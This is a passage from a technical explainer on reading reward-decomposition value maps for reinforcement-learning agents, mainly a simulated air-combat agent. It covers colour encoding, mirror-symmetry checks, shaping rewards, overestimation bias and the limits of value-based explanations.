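| 12, 6, 3 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | Orange | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| 10, 10, 2 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.20 | Yellow | 45%, 45%, 9% |
| 10, 9, 8 | 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 | Cream | 37%, 33%, 30% |

In the first state, the largest value is 12. Dividing each value by 12 gives 12/12 = 1 for red, 6/12 = 0.5 for green and 3/12 = 0.25 for blue. Full red with half as much green makes orange, and the small amount of blue makes it slightly paler.

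The colours contain the same information as the shares, at least when all the values have the same sign. A program can recover the shares by dividing each colour amount by the sum of the three. For the orange state, the sum is 1.75, so the largest share is 1/1.75, or 57%. People can't do this by eye, but they can learn what a few colours mean. Pure red, green or blue means that one reward type accounts for nearly all the expected reward. Yellow means that ATA and AA are about equal and LOS is small, while white means that all three are about equal. Because the largest component always gets full brightness, the map never contains black or dark grey, even where the agent expects very little reward.

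Colours between the landmarks are harder to judge. Saldiran and colleagues describe an orange stretch along one flight path as showing similar expectations for ATA and AA. But equal values would produce yellow, and a typical orange means the AA value is only about half to two thirds of the ATA value. If the map's designers read it this loosely, other people probably will too.

A complete map takes little computing time because the developer queries the networks instead of simulating fights. At a spacing of one degree, the map for one distance covers about 130,000 states. The map also has no gaps, because the networks return values for any input, including arrangements that the agent rarely or never met in training.

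Saldiran and colleagues made maps for distances of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres and calculated their regional table for 2,000 metres. Training episodes always began with the aircraft less than 1,500 metres apart, so the agent could experience the two longest distances only if the aircraft drew apart during a fight. The values at those distances probably rest on less training than those at closer range. Plotting how often training visited each part of the grid would show which values to treat with caution.

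Saldiran and colleagues found that the colours matched the regional table. The match is a useful check that the averages don't misrepresent the regions, but it is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right, because the same networks produced the colours and the table.

### Which plot suits which question

| Plot | What it covers | What it shows best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | One state, with all actions | Why one action ranked above another | No information about nearby states |
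| Line chart over time | One run | When expectations changed | Only covers situations in that run |
| Regional table | Large areas of the grid | Exact average shares, for comparing areas | Depends on boundaries drawn in advance |
| Colour map | Every point on the grid, for the chosen action | Where the balance between rewards shifts | Hard to read exactly, and limited to three types |
| One map per reward type | The same grid, repeated for each type | The size and sign of each component value | Slow to compare one point across several maps |

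The colour map is best for finding where the balance changes. A sharp border between colours shows an abrupt change, even in places nobody thought to check, and a gradual blend shows a slow one. A regional table can't distinguish these cases. If the AA share is 30% in one region and 50% in the next, the change could happen at the boundary or anywhere on either side of it.

A change of colour doesn't show which component value changed. A point can turn from red to yellow because the AA value rose or because the ATA value fell. Separate maps for each reward type would show which one changed, if they used the original component values and the same scale. They would also work for any number of reward types. But readers would have to find the same point on each map and remember what they saw, so small shifts in the balance would be easier to miss.

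Neither kind of map shows the actions that the agent rejected. Saldiran and colleagues used a bar chart to examine one state and found that the component values for all nine actions were almost the same. They had expected a much lower value for speeding up and turning right, since this would have put the agent in front of its opponent. On a map, that state would have had the same colour whether the other actions were nearly as good or much worse. A developer who finds an interesting point on a map therefore still needs the bar chart to examine the decision there.

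Saldiran and colleagues also plotted the agent's path during a run in three dimensions, with the two angles and the distance as axes, and coloured the path by the same rule. A line chart showed the component values over time. Together, the two plots show when each change in expectations occurred and at what position in the fight, but only for the states along that path.

### Why the colour map stops at three reward types

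The method gives each reward type one of the primary colours red, green and blue. Screens mix their colours from these three because human colour vision depends on three kinds of receptor, so there is no primary colour left for a fourth reward type. Saldiran and colleagues accept this limit. The method suits their agent, but it could not show all eight or nine reward types in Lunar Lander.

Developers can reduce the number of reward types by grouping them, since the expected values of the components can be added together. For Lunar Lander, they could combine the two engine penalties into a fuel component, all the shaping rewards into a second, and landing and crashing into a third. However, values of opposite sign cancel within a group, so a state with a high expected landing reward and a high expected crash penalty could look as if neither mattered. Developers could also give each reward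 type its own colour and paint every point in the colour of the dominant type, using a paler shade when its share is smaller. This works for perhaps six or eight types, but it hides which type is second largest.

Even with three types, the colours are not equally bright. On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of the brightness of white, red about 21% and blue about 7%. An area where AA dominates therefore looks much brighter than one where LOS dominates to the same degree, and a reader could easily assume the brighter area is more important.

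A more serious problem is that colour-blind readers may misjudge which type of reward dominates. Red–green colour blindness, the most common form, affects about 8% of men of northern European descent. On these maps, red stands for pointing at the target and green for being behind it, the two rewards with the highest weights. A state with component values of 12, 6 and 3 is orange, and one with 6, 12 and 3 is yellowish green. People with this condition often confuse these two colours. Air forces usually test their pilots' colour vision, but the engineers who debug the agent may never have been tested.

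Using red for ATA, blue for AA and green for LOS would make the two main rewards easier to tell apart, but ATA and LOS would then be easy to confuse. Outlining and labelling the areas where each reward type dominates would let everyone find the dominant type without relying on colour. A triangular legend, with one reward type at each corner and white in the middle, would help readers judge the mixtures. For exact comparisons, separate maps that run from light to dark in a single colour are safer, because they depend only on brightness.

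## Reading shifts in expectation: the air-combat agent

Saldiran and colleagues compared their agent's component values between regions of the air battle, between mirror-image positions, and from moment to moment in simulated flights. They found something unexpected in each comparison. They attribute these unexpected results mainly to uneven training and a flawed policy, but some have other possible explanations.

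### From one region to the next

The paper's regional table covers aircraft 2,000 metres apart. In the first quadrant, where both angles are positive, one reward type dominates three of the four regions. The last column below follows from how the regions are defined.

| Region | Dominant reward type | Which angle is already good at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | ATA (pointing at the target) | ATA |
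| Offensive | ATA | ATA, and in places AA |
| Defensive | ATA | Neither |
| Neutral | AA (being behind the target) | AA |

The shares were fairly even in the head-on region. AA and LOS, the distance reward, had roughly equal shares there and in the defensive region, where ATA's share was larger. Because AA has twice the weight of LOS, Saldiran and colleagues conclude that the reward weights did not fully carry over into the trained agent. But the shares also depend on how much of each available reward the agent earns. An agent that always keeps a good distance and earns half of the available AA reward would collect 0.2 from each (0.2 × 1 for distance and 0.4 × 0.5 for AA).

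They suggest that a pilot would have expected something else in two regions. In the defensive region, a pilot might be cautious and try to get behind the target instead of turning to face it, and this would favour AA. In the neutral region, they take the dominance of AA as a hint that the agent is less aggressive than an operator might expect.

The starting positions alone may explain the neutral result. In that region the target is flying away and the agent is somewhere behind it, so the agent collects AA reward from the first step but has to turn round before it can collect much ATA reward. AA could therefore have the largest share even if the agent had no preference for a defensive posture. The reverse applies in the head-on region, where the agent is already pointing at the target and can collect ATA reward from the start.

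The defensive region is more informative. Neither angle is good at the start, so ATA's lead must come from rewards the agent expects to collect later. Saldiran and colleagues infer that the agent prioritizes regaining an offensive position. ATA could also lead because its reward is easier to get, since the agent can point at the target by turning, while getting behind it also depends on where the target goes.

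Training also gave the agent little reason to be cautious. The training opponent moved at random, so it did not take advantage when it was behind the agent, and none of the three reward types penalises being shot. If the pilot's expectation is right, the developer may need to change the opponent or the rewards, because more of the same training would not teach the agent about this danger.

A difference between pilot and agent doesn't show which of them is right. Saldiran and colleagues suggest that pilots could also use the regional explanations to learn which rewards to favour. Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, adapt several explanation methods to simulated air battles and also suggest that they could help train military personnel. But pilots may not learn good defence from an agent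 that has only faced random opponents.

It is safer to compare regions using numbers than colours. Saldiran and colleagues report from the table that ATA's share grows from the head-on region to the defensive region. But when they describe the colour map, they call the head-on region mainly red, the colour for ATA, and the defensive region balanced with a lean towards red. A reader who had only the description of the colours would think that ATA's share shrinks.

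### Between mirror-image positions

Left-right symmetry gives a stricter standard than a pilot's expectation, which is a matter of judgement. A reader can check whether the values for mirror-image situations differ without knowing the correct values.

Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, prove the underlying result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Write ms for the mirror image of state s and ma for the mirror image of action a, so that a left turn becomes a right turn. Suppose that mirroring changes neither the rewards nor the probabilities of what happens next, and that the policy chooses the mirrored action in every mirrored state. Then

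Q(ms, ma) = Q(s, a).

Every possible run from s has a mirrored counterpart from ms with the same probability and rewards, so the averages are equal. The same argument applies to each component value, as long as mirroring doesn't affect any individual reward type.

The air-combat agent failed this test. The first and third quadrants mirror each other, and AA was the dominant reward type in the neutral regions of both, but the shares of all three reward types differed between them. Saldiran and colleagues infer that the policy is inconsistent and the training unbalanced, possibly because of the random starting positions. They add that the comparison reveals such problems without extensive simulation.

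The comparison does reveal that something differs, but there are several candidates for what it is:

| Possible cause of the mismatch | How a developer can check |
|---|---|
| The task itself is not symmetric | Fly the same manoeuvre and its mirror image, and compare the rewards |
| The policy acts differently on the two sides | Compare the chosen actions at matching points |
| The forecasts are wrong on at least one side | Compare them with the rewards received in simulated runs |
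| Two equally good tactics bring different mixtures of reward | Compare the total values, which should still match |

To illustrate the last cause, suppose that turning hard and turning gently have the same total value, but the hard turn brings more ATA reward and the gentle one more AA reward. An agent that turns hard to the left and gently to the right would have different shares on the two sides but the same total value. A mismatch in total value is therefore more worrying than a mismatch in the shares, but neither the regional table nor the colour map shows total values.

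The task itself probably didn't cause the asymmetry here, since the simulated aircraft can turn equally sharply either way and nothing suggests that the random opponent favoured one side. Other tasks are less symmetric. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) points out that real robots have imperfections, and that it is unclear whether perfectly symmetric movement is mechanically best for them. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) covers tasks where symmetry holds in some states and fails in others. It trains two models to predict the next step, requires only one of them to respect the symmetry, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the symmetry has broken. A developer could use the same comparison to decide where on a value map the mirror test applies.

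### Why the mismatch shrank at close range

Saldiran and colleagues repeated the comparison on their four colour maps, from 2,000 metres down to 500. The closer the aircraft were, the more alike the mirror-image quadrants looked. They describe this as the agent's expectations converging at close range. They judged the maps by eye and give no measure of the mismatch, so only the direction of the trend is clear.

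Training could easily have produced the mismatch at long range. Saldiran and colleagues state that random starts ensured the agent explored the whole state space, but every episode began with the aircraft less than 2,000 metres apart. At 2,000 metres, the networks probably had to extrapolate for many arrangements, and their extrapolations need not be symmetric. This supports their suspicion of unbalanced training, but the imbalance would be between near and far instead of between left and right. The mismatch might then be mostly forecasting error, which matters little if the agent seldom fights at that distance.

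Positions in which the aircraft face each other from 2,000 metres would be especially rare in training, because the aircraft would first have to separate and then turn round. If sparse training is the cause, the mismatch should be worst there.

The way the map turns values into colours may add to the effect. If the component values are 10, 6 and 4, the first has a 50% share, and the share rises to 52% if the network overestimates that component by 1. With values of 2, 1.2 and 0.8, the first share is also 50%, but the same error raises it to 60%. If the agent expects less total reward at long range, equal errors would change the colours more there.

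### Two mirrored flights

Saldiran and colleagues tested whether such differences affect behaviour by flying the agent from two mirror-image positions in the neutral region. Both flights began with the aircraft 1,000 metres apart at 150 metres per second, and the target flew straight ahead.

| | First flight | Second flight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ATA and AA angles | −135° and 45° | 135° and −45° |
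| First manoeuvre | Sharp left turn | Sharp right turn |
| Component values in the first 10 seconds | Similar at first, then ATA dominant during the turn | Much the same |
| Afterwards | The agent speeds up and closes in, and the LOS value rises | The agent does not speed up or get close, and the LOS value falls |

In the first flight, the component values fit the manoeuvre well. The distance between the aircraft first doubled because they were flying apart, each initially moving away at about 106 metres per second along the line between them. ATA's contribution levelled off after about 8 seconds, once the agent was pointing at the target. LOS's contribution then grew as the distance fell from about 2,000 to 1,000 metres.

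Saldiran and colleagues used a bar chart to examine the second flight 20 seconds after the start. Slowing down had the highest total value, most of it from AA, but the LOS component was highest for speeding up and turning left. They conclude that these contradictory preferences while the aircraft were far apart indicate a problem with the policy.

The flights are better evidence of a problem than the contradiction, because reward types often favour different actions and an agent has to be able to act against one of them. The first flight shows that the agent can close in on this target. In a symmetric simulation, it could have flown the mirror image of that path and earned the same rewards. If the second flight earned less, as the falling LOS value suggests, the agent flew worse than it could have.

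The chart also doesn't show why slowing down had the highest total. AA made up most of the total for that action, but it may have been almost as high for speeding up, in which case it had little to do with the choice. A reward difference chart would settle this. If the margin was as small as in the state described earlier, where all nine actions had almost the same component values, a small error in any of the three networks could have changed the action.

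The reward design makes such errors more likely to matter. Once the agent is behind a target flying straight and is pointing at it, both angles stay good at any distance. Only the LOS reward, which has the smallest weight, gives the agent a reason to catch up. A developer might fix the fault by raising that weight, without necessarily changing how training covers the two sides.

The first 10 seconds deserve as much attention as the snapshot because the two flights had similar LOS values until their outcomes began to diverge. The forecast may not have accounted for the agent hanging back, or discounting may have given very little weight to events more than 10 seconds away. The forecast may also have been reasonable for the randomly moving targets used in training but wrong for one that never turned.

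Saldiran and colleagues write that they could not have investigated the agent's decision in this way without reward decomposition. That is true of the disagreement between components, which a total value would have hidden. But the simulation exposed the failure to close in, and anyone who plotted the distance would have seen it. The maps did not predict it either. At 1,000 metres, where both flights began, the mirror-image quadrants already looked more alike than at longer range.

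### The agent against a copy of itself

In another simulation, Saldiran and colleagues had the same agent fly both the blue and red aircraft, starting from positions they describe as equally offensive.

On the colour-coded plot of the flight, blue's path began white because the three component values were similar. Blue held its course for 5 seconds, and the path turned green as the AA value rose. Blue then turned sharply left towards red, and by about 10 seconds the path was orange because the ATA value had risen too. Saldiran and colleagues infer that the agent expected first to get behind the target and then to line up with it.

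Blue spent the next 10 seconds in pure pursuit, pointing straight at red while closing in. Red then turned right and blue overshot, with its nose now pointing behind red, and the ATA value fell. Blue turned sharply to line up again while red accelerated to escape. Saldiran and colleagues stopped the simulation at 55 seconds, when the two had settled into a circling contest that neither could win. Blue had held the better position for most of the fight, although the same agent flew both aircraft.

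The colours follow the manoeuvres closely, but they are not forecasts of this particular fight, because red, unlike the training opponent, was trying to get behind blue. The order of the colours fits a plan to get behind the target and then line up, but it fits equally well if the AA value rose in the first 5 seconds only because of how red was moving.

Whether blue's advantage shows a fault depends on how the aircraft were positioned at the equal start. If they are flying in opposite directions and each has the other 60° to its right, both copies receive the same input and choose the same action. The fight should then stay balanced, even if the policy is much better at turning left than right. But if their courses converge, so that one has its opponent 60° to the right and the other has its opponent 60° to the left, a policy that handles left and right differently can give one side the advantage.

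The two aircraft in the simulation behaved differently, so the start was either converging or not exactly equal, unless the simulator treated them differently. A developer can use both kinds of start to look for the cause. An advantage that appears when both copies receive the same input suggests a cause in the simulator, while one that appears only in mirrored starts suggests a cause in the policy.

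### State the expectation, compare, then simulate

Saldiran and colleagues recommend comparing the dominant reward types with what a human would expect and investigating any differences. The human's expectation needs to be recorded before seeing the results, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. For example, they interpret AA's dominance in the neutral region both as the agent expecting a more advantageous position behind its target and as a sign of a more defensive posture. If they had written down beforehand what each interpretation predicted, the result could have supported at most one of the two.

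For this agent, a careful reading would go as follows:

1. Before opening the map, write down which reward type should dominate in each region, roughly by how much, and why. Take into account which rewards the agent already collects in its starting position.
2. Compare the map with these expectations, and each position with its mirror image. Look at the total values and the original component values as well as the shares.
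3. For each surprise, check how often training visited that part of the grid.
4. Simulate flights from the surprising positions and from their mirror images. Compare the outcomes, and compare the rewards received with the forecasts.
5. Change the training or the rewards only if the simulated behaviour is worse than it should be.

The fourth step needs more than one pair of flights. The trained agent always makes the same choice in the same state, so repeating a flight against a target that flies straight would give the same result. A developer should instead vary the speeds, angles and distances a little and mirror every start. The simulator also has to keep the reward types separate. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat at longer range, has a function that returns each term of the reward for diagnosis and plotting. A developer needs these received rewards to test the forecasts.

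The team had already run performance tests of this kind in *Analyzing RL Agent Competency in Air Combat* (Hasanzade, Saldiran and colleagues, 2023). They trained agents for different starting geometries and found that the geometry notably affected how well the agents fought. They also pitted identical agents against each other from symmetric positions and treated any lopsided result as a possible sign of exploration problems in training. When they compared different agents, each advantage showed up in specific situations. Such tests measure the outcome of a fight directly, so they work even if the component values are wrong. They can show whether a problem is real but not why it occurs, though the map can suggest a reason.

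An agent's results can vary widely between regions. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021) reports win rates over 10,000 simulated episodes for agents trained in three ways. One agent won 73.32% of the time from a head-on start but only 6.61% from a disadvantageous one. Another won 7.43% of the time from the head-on start and never from the disadvantageous one. An overall win rate would not show these weaknesses, just as the average over a large region can hide a shift within it.

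A mirrored test can also show whether the agent would do better by copying its own behaviour from the other side. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pac-Man and highway driving. Its program extracts simple rules from what an agent does, such as not going north into a wall when there is no food that way. It then rotates or mirrors each rule, forces the agent to obey the new versions in simulation, and checks whether the reward goes up. If it does, the agent had learned something in one situation that it failed to apply in a related one.

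They found such weaknesses in all eleven environments, in 5% to 16% of the tests. Some of these will be false alarms, since they accepted any improvement with a p-value below 0.05. The gains from combining the best rules are more convincing. In one highway task, the combined rules raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, while training for twice as long only raised it to 74.3. For the air-combat agent, the equivalent test would be to make it take the mirrored actions of the first flight during the second. If the agent then closed in and collected more reward, the policy itself would be flawed, not only its forecasts.

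One way to fix a confirmed left–right fault is to add a mirrored copy of every training experience, which doubles the data. *Deep deterministic policy gradient with symmetric data augmentation* (2024) applies this to controlling a fixed-wing aircraft, after checking that the aircraft model is symmetric. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) goes further by training the network to give nearly equal values to symmetric states. Both methods make the mirror test easier to pass, so a map whose two sides match is then weaker evidence that the forecasts are good. The values on the two sides could agree and both be wrong, and only comparing them with the rewards received would reveal the error.

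## What the maps can and cannot tell an operator

A reward type's share in a value map measures how much of that reward the agent expects after its choice, which can be very different from the reason for the choice. An operator who sees one reward type dominate a region of the map will probably still conclude that the agent acts there to get that reward. Saldiran and colleagues encourage this reading by describing a reward type's share as the degree to which it influences the choice of action.

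### The largest expectation need not be the reason

Suppose a driving agent has two actions to choose from:

| | Progress | Smoothness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Action B | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| B minus A | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The agent takes B. Progress accounts for 10 of the 13 points it expects from B, or 77%, so a map would show this state mostly in the colour for progress. But the agent expects the same progress from both actions, so it chooses B for the smoothness reward, which accounts for the other 23%. Without the progress reward it would still choose B, and without the smoothness reward it would have no reason to prefer either action.

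The dominant reward type can count against the chosen action. If A's component values were 12 and 0, the agent would still take B, by 13 points to 12. Progress would still have a share of 77%, although A scored higher on it.

The most troubling case for safety is a penalty that the agent successfully avoids, because the better the agent avoids a danger, the less that danger appears on its map. Suppose braking has an expected reward of 8 for progress and 0 for crashing, while driving on has 10 for progress and −50 for crashing. The agent brakes only because of the crash penalty, but that penalty is zero for the chosen action, so the map shows only progress.

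In all three cases, the share depends on the size of a component value, while the choice depends on differences between actions. Each component value can be split into two parts:

Q_c(s, a) = B_c(s) + D_c(s, a)

B_c(s) is the lowest value of type c among the actions available in state s, and D_c(s, a) is the amount by which action a's value of type c exceeds it. Every action's value of type c includes B_c(s), so it cancels when the agent compares actions, but it counts in full towards the share.

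The part of the value common to all actions is often by far the larger one. A component value covers the whole future, but the action being compared lasts only one step, after which the agent returns to its usual policy. For example, an agent that earns 1 point at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a total value of 100. If it earns nothing on the first step, the value is still 99, and those 99 points have no bearing on which action is better.

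The air-combat agent probably had values of this kind. Saldiran and colleagues used a bar chart to examine a state in which the enemy was in front of the agent and within firing range. The agent slowed down and turned right, which they attributed to its higher component values for ATA (pointing at the target) and AA (being behind it) than for LOS (distance). But each component's value was nearly the same for all nine actions. The agent expected almost as much ATA and AA reward from speeding up or turning left, so those high values can't explain why it did neither.

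These nearly equal forecasts may have been right, because each action commands a change of at most 10 metres per second in speed and 20 degrees in heading, which the agent can largely reverse at the next step. Or the networks may have failed to learn differences that matter. A developer could check by starting nine simulations from that state, one with each action, and then letting the agent continue.

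A map could show differences directly by colouring each state by the chosen action's component values minus the runner-up's. The influence measure has a similar purpose for continuous actions. But a difference map would be patchy where the runner-up changes from one grid point to the next, and small differences are sensitive to error. A forecast error of 1 in a state with a total value of 100 hardly changes the shares, but it could erase or double a difference of 1 between two actions. Smooth colours on a share map therefore don't show that the agent's reasons are equally stable.

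### Changing the picture without changing the policy

Suppose a developer adds a constant 0.1 to one reward type at every step, in a task that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the component value rises by

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ) = 0.1 / 0.01 = 10.

It rises by 10 in every state and for every action, so the ranking of the actions stays the same and so does the best policy. The map can still change completely. Here is the effect on one of the invented states used earlier to explain the colours:

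| | ATA | AA | LOS | Dominant reward type | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 6 | 3 | ATA, 57% | Orange |
| With 0.1 added to LOS at every step | 12 | 6 | 13 | LOS, 42% | Light purple |

An operator comparing the two maps would think that the agent had become preoccupied with distance, although it would fly exactly as before.

Every reward has a zero point that someone had to choose. A distance reward could run from 0 at the worst distance to 1 at the best, or from −1 to 0. In an endless task, the same behaviour is optimal under both versions, but their component values differ by 100 everywhere. A component's share therefore depends partly on this choice, and comparing shares between agents is only safe if their rewards use the same zero points.

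In tasks that can end, a constant bonus may also change the policy. The bonus of 0.1 per step is worth about 0.96 over 10 steps and 6.34 over 100, which gives the agent a reason to delay the end of a run if it can. If the agent's actions can't affect the length of a run, and every run has the same length, the constant again makes no difference to its choices.

Shaping rewards can have the same effect on a map. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a score, Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. Over three steps, the discounted rewards are:

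- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

All but two terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). As the run continues, the first term shrinks towards zero if the potential is bounded. The component value of the shaping reward is therefore −Φ(s₀), regardless of which actions the agent takes in s₀ and afterwards. In tasks that end, the same result holds if the final state has a potential of zero.

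Such a component can dominate a map without influencing any of the agent's choices. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the target in hundreds of metres. The component value is then 20 at a distance of 2,000 metres and 5 at 500 metres. A series of maps at decreasing distances would only reproduce the designer's formula with the sign reversed, although the shaping reward would seem to lose importance as the aircraft closed in.

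Difference charts show this, because the correct difference between any two actions is zero. But Juozapaitis and colleagues found that in Lunar Lander, shaping rewards dominated the differences too. Either the game's shaping rewards don't have exactly this form or the forecasts were inaccurate.

### What the colours leave out

Turning component values into colours or regional averages also discards information. In each row of this table, the two cases would look the same:

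| Information lost | Two cases that look the same | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Component values of 12, 6, 3 and of −12, 6, 3 | One map per reward type, with different colours for gains and losses |
| Overall size | Component values of 12, 6, 3 and of 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 | A map of the total value |
| Spread within a region | Shares of 50% and 50% in every state, or 90% and 10% in half the states and the reverse in the rest | The range of shares as well as the average |
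| Rejected actions | A chosen action worth 21 with a runner-up worth 20.9, or with a runner-up worth 5 | A map of the gap between the two best actions |
| Variables not on the map | A target flying at 100 metres per second, or at 250 | Further maps, if the agent has the information |

Losing the sign lets the same formula work for rewards and penalties, which Saldiran and colleagues present as an advantage. But it also hides the difference between the two cases in the first row, whose total values are 21 and −3. A large negative component value for the chosen action means that the agent expects to incur the penalty even after making its best choice. This could be the most urgent warning on the map for an operator, but Saldiran and colleagues suggest that a dominant penalty means the agent is choosing actions to avoid it.

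The colours also don't show the overall size of the expected reward, so a fighter in a strong position can have the same colours as one with almost no further expected reward. The spread between states is lost only in the regional table, because a colour map shows each state separately.

The last row of the table covers two different problems. One is that the developer holds some of the agent's inputs fixed while drawing the map, as Saldiran and colleagues do with distance. A highway agent that receives 25 numbers would need 23 of them fixed for a two-dimensional map, and a colour boundary in light traffic might be in a different place in heavy traffic. Drawing more maps helps, but no practical number could cover every combination of the fixed inputs.

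Other variables are missing from the agent's input altogether. Saldiran and colleagues wanted to imitate a human pilot's limited perception, so they gave the agent relative measurements and nothing specific to the target aircraft. The measurements they define are all distances and angles, so the networks return the same forecast for a slow target and a fast one, even though the speed of a target flying away determines whether the agent can catch it. No extra map could separate the two cases, because the networks can at best average over the speeds that occurred in training.

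Real air combat would make this worse. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire list uncertainty, partial observability and adversarial dynamics among the conditions agents must cope with. Partial observability means the agent can't see everything that affects the outcome.

### Grid states that the agent never reaches

Saldiran and colleagues criticise methods such as HIGHLIGHTS for selecting from the limited number of states that occur in simulated runs. They call the resulting explanations anecdotal and unrepresentative of the whole policy. A grid avoids this problem, but it gives a position that never occurs the same area as one that occurs in every fight.

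Averaging over the grid instead of over the agent's time can change which reward type dominates a region. Suppose a region has two equal halves, and the agent spends 95% of its time there in one of them. In that half, the average shares are 40% for ATA and 60% for AA. In the other half, they are 80% and 20%. ATA dominates with 60% when the shares are averaged over the grid, but AA dominates with 58% when they are weighted by the time the agent spends in each half.

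Both averages are correct. The grid average describes the forecasts over all positions in the region, while the time-weighted average describes what the agent usually expects when it is there. An operator who wants to know what to expect on a normal flight needs the time-weighted average.

Some grid states may be impossible. If a developer maps two of the highway agent's inputs and holds the others at their averages, those averages could put two cars in the same spot. The networks would still return component values for that state, and the colours wouldn't show that it can't exist.

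Developers should count how often the agent visits each possible state, both during training and once it is finished. If the agent visited a state often in training but now avoids it, the forecast there may be good, but an operator will seldom need it. A state that is common in operation but was rare in training is more worrying. Developers could use faint colours on the map where training visits were few, and add contour lines to show the finished agent's visits.

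The maps should still include states that the agent never reaches by itself, because it could be put in one. A human pilot might hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, or an opponent might force the agent into an unfamiliar position. An operator would want to know beforehand whether the agent's forecasts in such states have any support.

### Whether the forecasts are accurate

Even in familiar states, the networks can be wrong. One cause is that an agent picks the action with the highest forecast, and a forecast is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. Suppose nine actions all have a true value of 20, half from ATA and half from LOS. The networks' errors are independent, follow a normal distribution and average zero, but ATA is harder to predict:

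| | ATA | LOS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value of every action | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Average forecast for the chosen action | 14.2 | 10.5 | 24.7 |

The largest of nine such errors is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the total value of the chosen action is too high by 4.7. ATA accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the total error and so for nine tenths of the excess, which raises its share on the map from 50% to 58%. The reward type the network predicts worst therefore appears more important than it is. In a real network, the errors for different actions tend to rise and fall together, which makes the effect smaller. It should be greatest where the actions are nearly equal in value, as they were in the bar chart of the air-combat agent.

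Saldiran and colleagues used double DQN to limit overestimation, but double DQN only changes the training targets. A program that draws the map uses the same networks to choose the best action and to estimate its component values, which reintroduces some of the bias.

A developer can avoid this by recording many runs of the finished agent and fitting new networks to the rewards it received, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the landing reward in Lunar Lander. A map drawn from the new networks would estimate the rewards that follow the agent's actions, while a map drawn from the original networks would show the forecasts the agent uses to choose those actions. Where the two maps differ by more than the new networks' error, the agent is probably using wrong forecasts.

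A developer can also test the maps with potential-based shaping, because the correct forecast is known in advance. The developer adds a shaping component with a weight of zero, so it does not affect the agent's choices, and trains a separate network to forecast it. The forecast should be −Φ(s) at every grid point. Large errors in part of the map would suggest that training did not cover that part well enough. Small errors would be weaker evidence that the other forecasts are accurate, since the other reward types may be harder to forecast.

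Comparing the forecasts directly with simulated runs remains the best test, but the runs must be long enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant reward at every step, rewards more than 100 steps away make up 37% of the discounted total, and those more than about 460 steps away still make up 1%. A developer who stops every run after 100 steps could therefore mistake an accurate forecast for one that is far too high.

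These tests matter even for an agent that performs well. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that relying on value forecasts in real-world decisions may reinforce biases or lead to wrong conclusions.

### Whether the forecasts steer the agent

Even an accurate forecast doesn't explain an agent's action if the agent doesn't use that forecast to choose the action. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) therefore treats an explanation as sound only if the agent forms its preferences from the forecasts. The agents in that paper forecast quantities with a clear meaning and calculate their action values from those forecasts. But the calculation is non-linear, so it can be difficult to compare how much each forecast contributed.

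The air-combat agent meets the condition in a simpler way, since it adds up three component values and takes the action with the highest sum. Many other agents don't. Policy-gradient methods train a policy directly, by making actions more likely when they lead to high returns. The rule for improving the policy is

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

where J is the agent's expected return, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters. The Q-value sets how strongly each action is encouraged. Once training is over, the agent only needs π.

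Writing about animal and human behaviour, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that policy-gradient methods need values for learning, though not for acting. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent uses the return from each run as its estimate of the value and keeps no lasting record of it. Other versions train a critic, which a developer can split by reward type and plot.

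Deleting the value networks after training would affect these agents very differently:

| Agent | How it picks an action | Effect of deleting its value networks |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with reward decomposition | Highest sum of component values | It can no longer choose |
| Actor-critic agent, such as SAC-D | Policy network | None |
| REINFORCE agent | Policy network | It has none to delete |

In an actor-critic agent, a map of the critic's estimates can still forecast rewards well, but it can't show how the agent chooses its actions, because the policy network alone does that. The critic helped train the policy, but the policy may lag behind the critic's latest estimates or be too simple to follow them everywhere. Developers can check for such mismatches by comparing the policy's action at each grid point with the action the critic rates highest. This check doesn't work for critics that estimate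 only the value of a state, because they don't rate individual actions.

This limits how widely developers can use the 2024 method. Saldiran and colleagues note that most research on air combat uses policy-based methods, which typically can't produce global explanations from the model itself. An air force could therefore want to use an agent whose component values, if it has any, aren't used to choose its actions.

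Fox and Loewenstein raise a more basic problem. The usual definition of value assumes, among other things, that the agent observes the full state and is indifferent to risk. If these assumptions fail, researchers may have to reconsider what value means. An agent that can't observe its opponent's speed violates the first assumption. Its component values may still be useful averages, but they are not the values of its actual situation.

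### The dispute over value-based explanations

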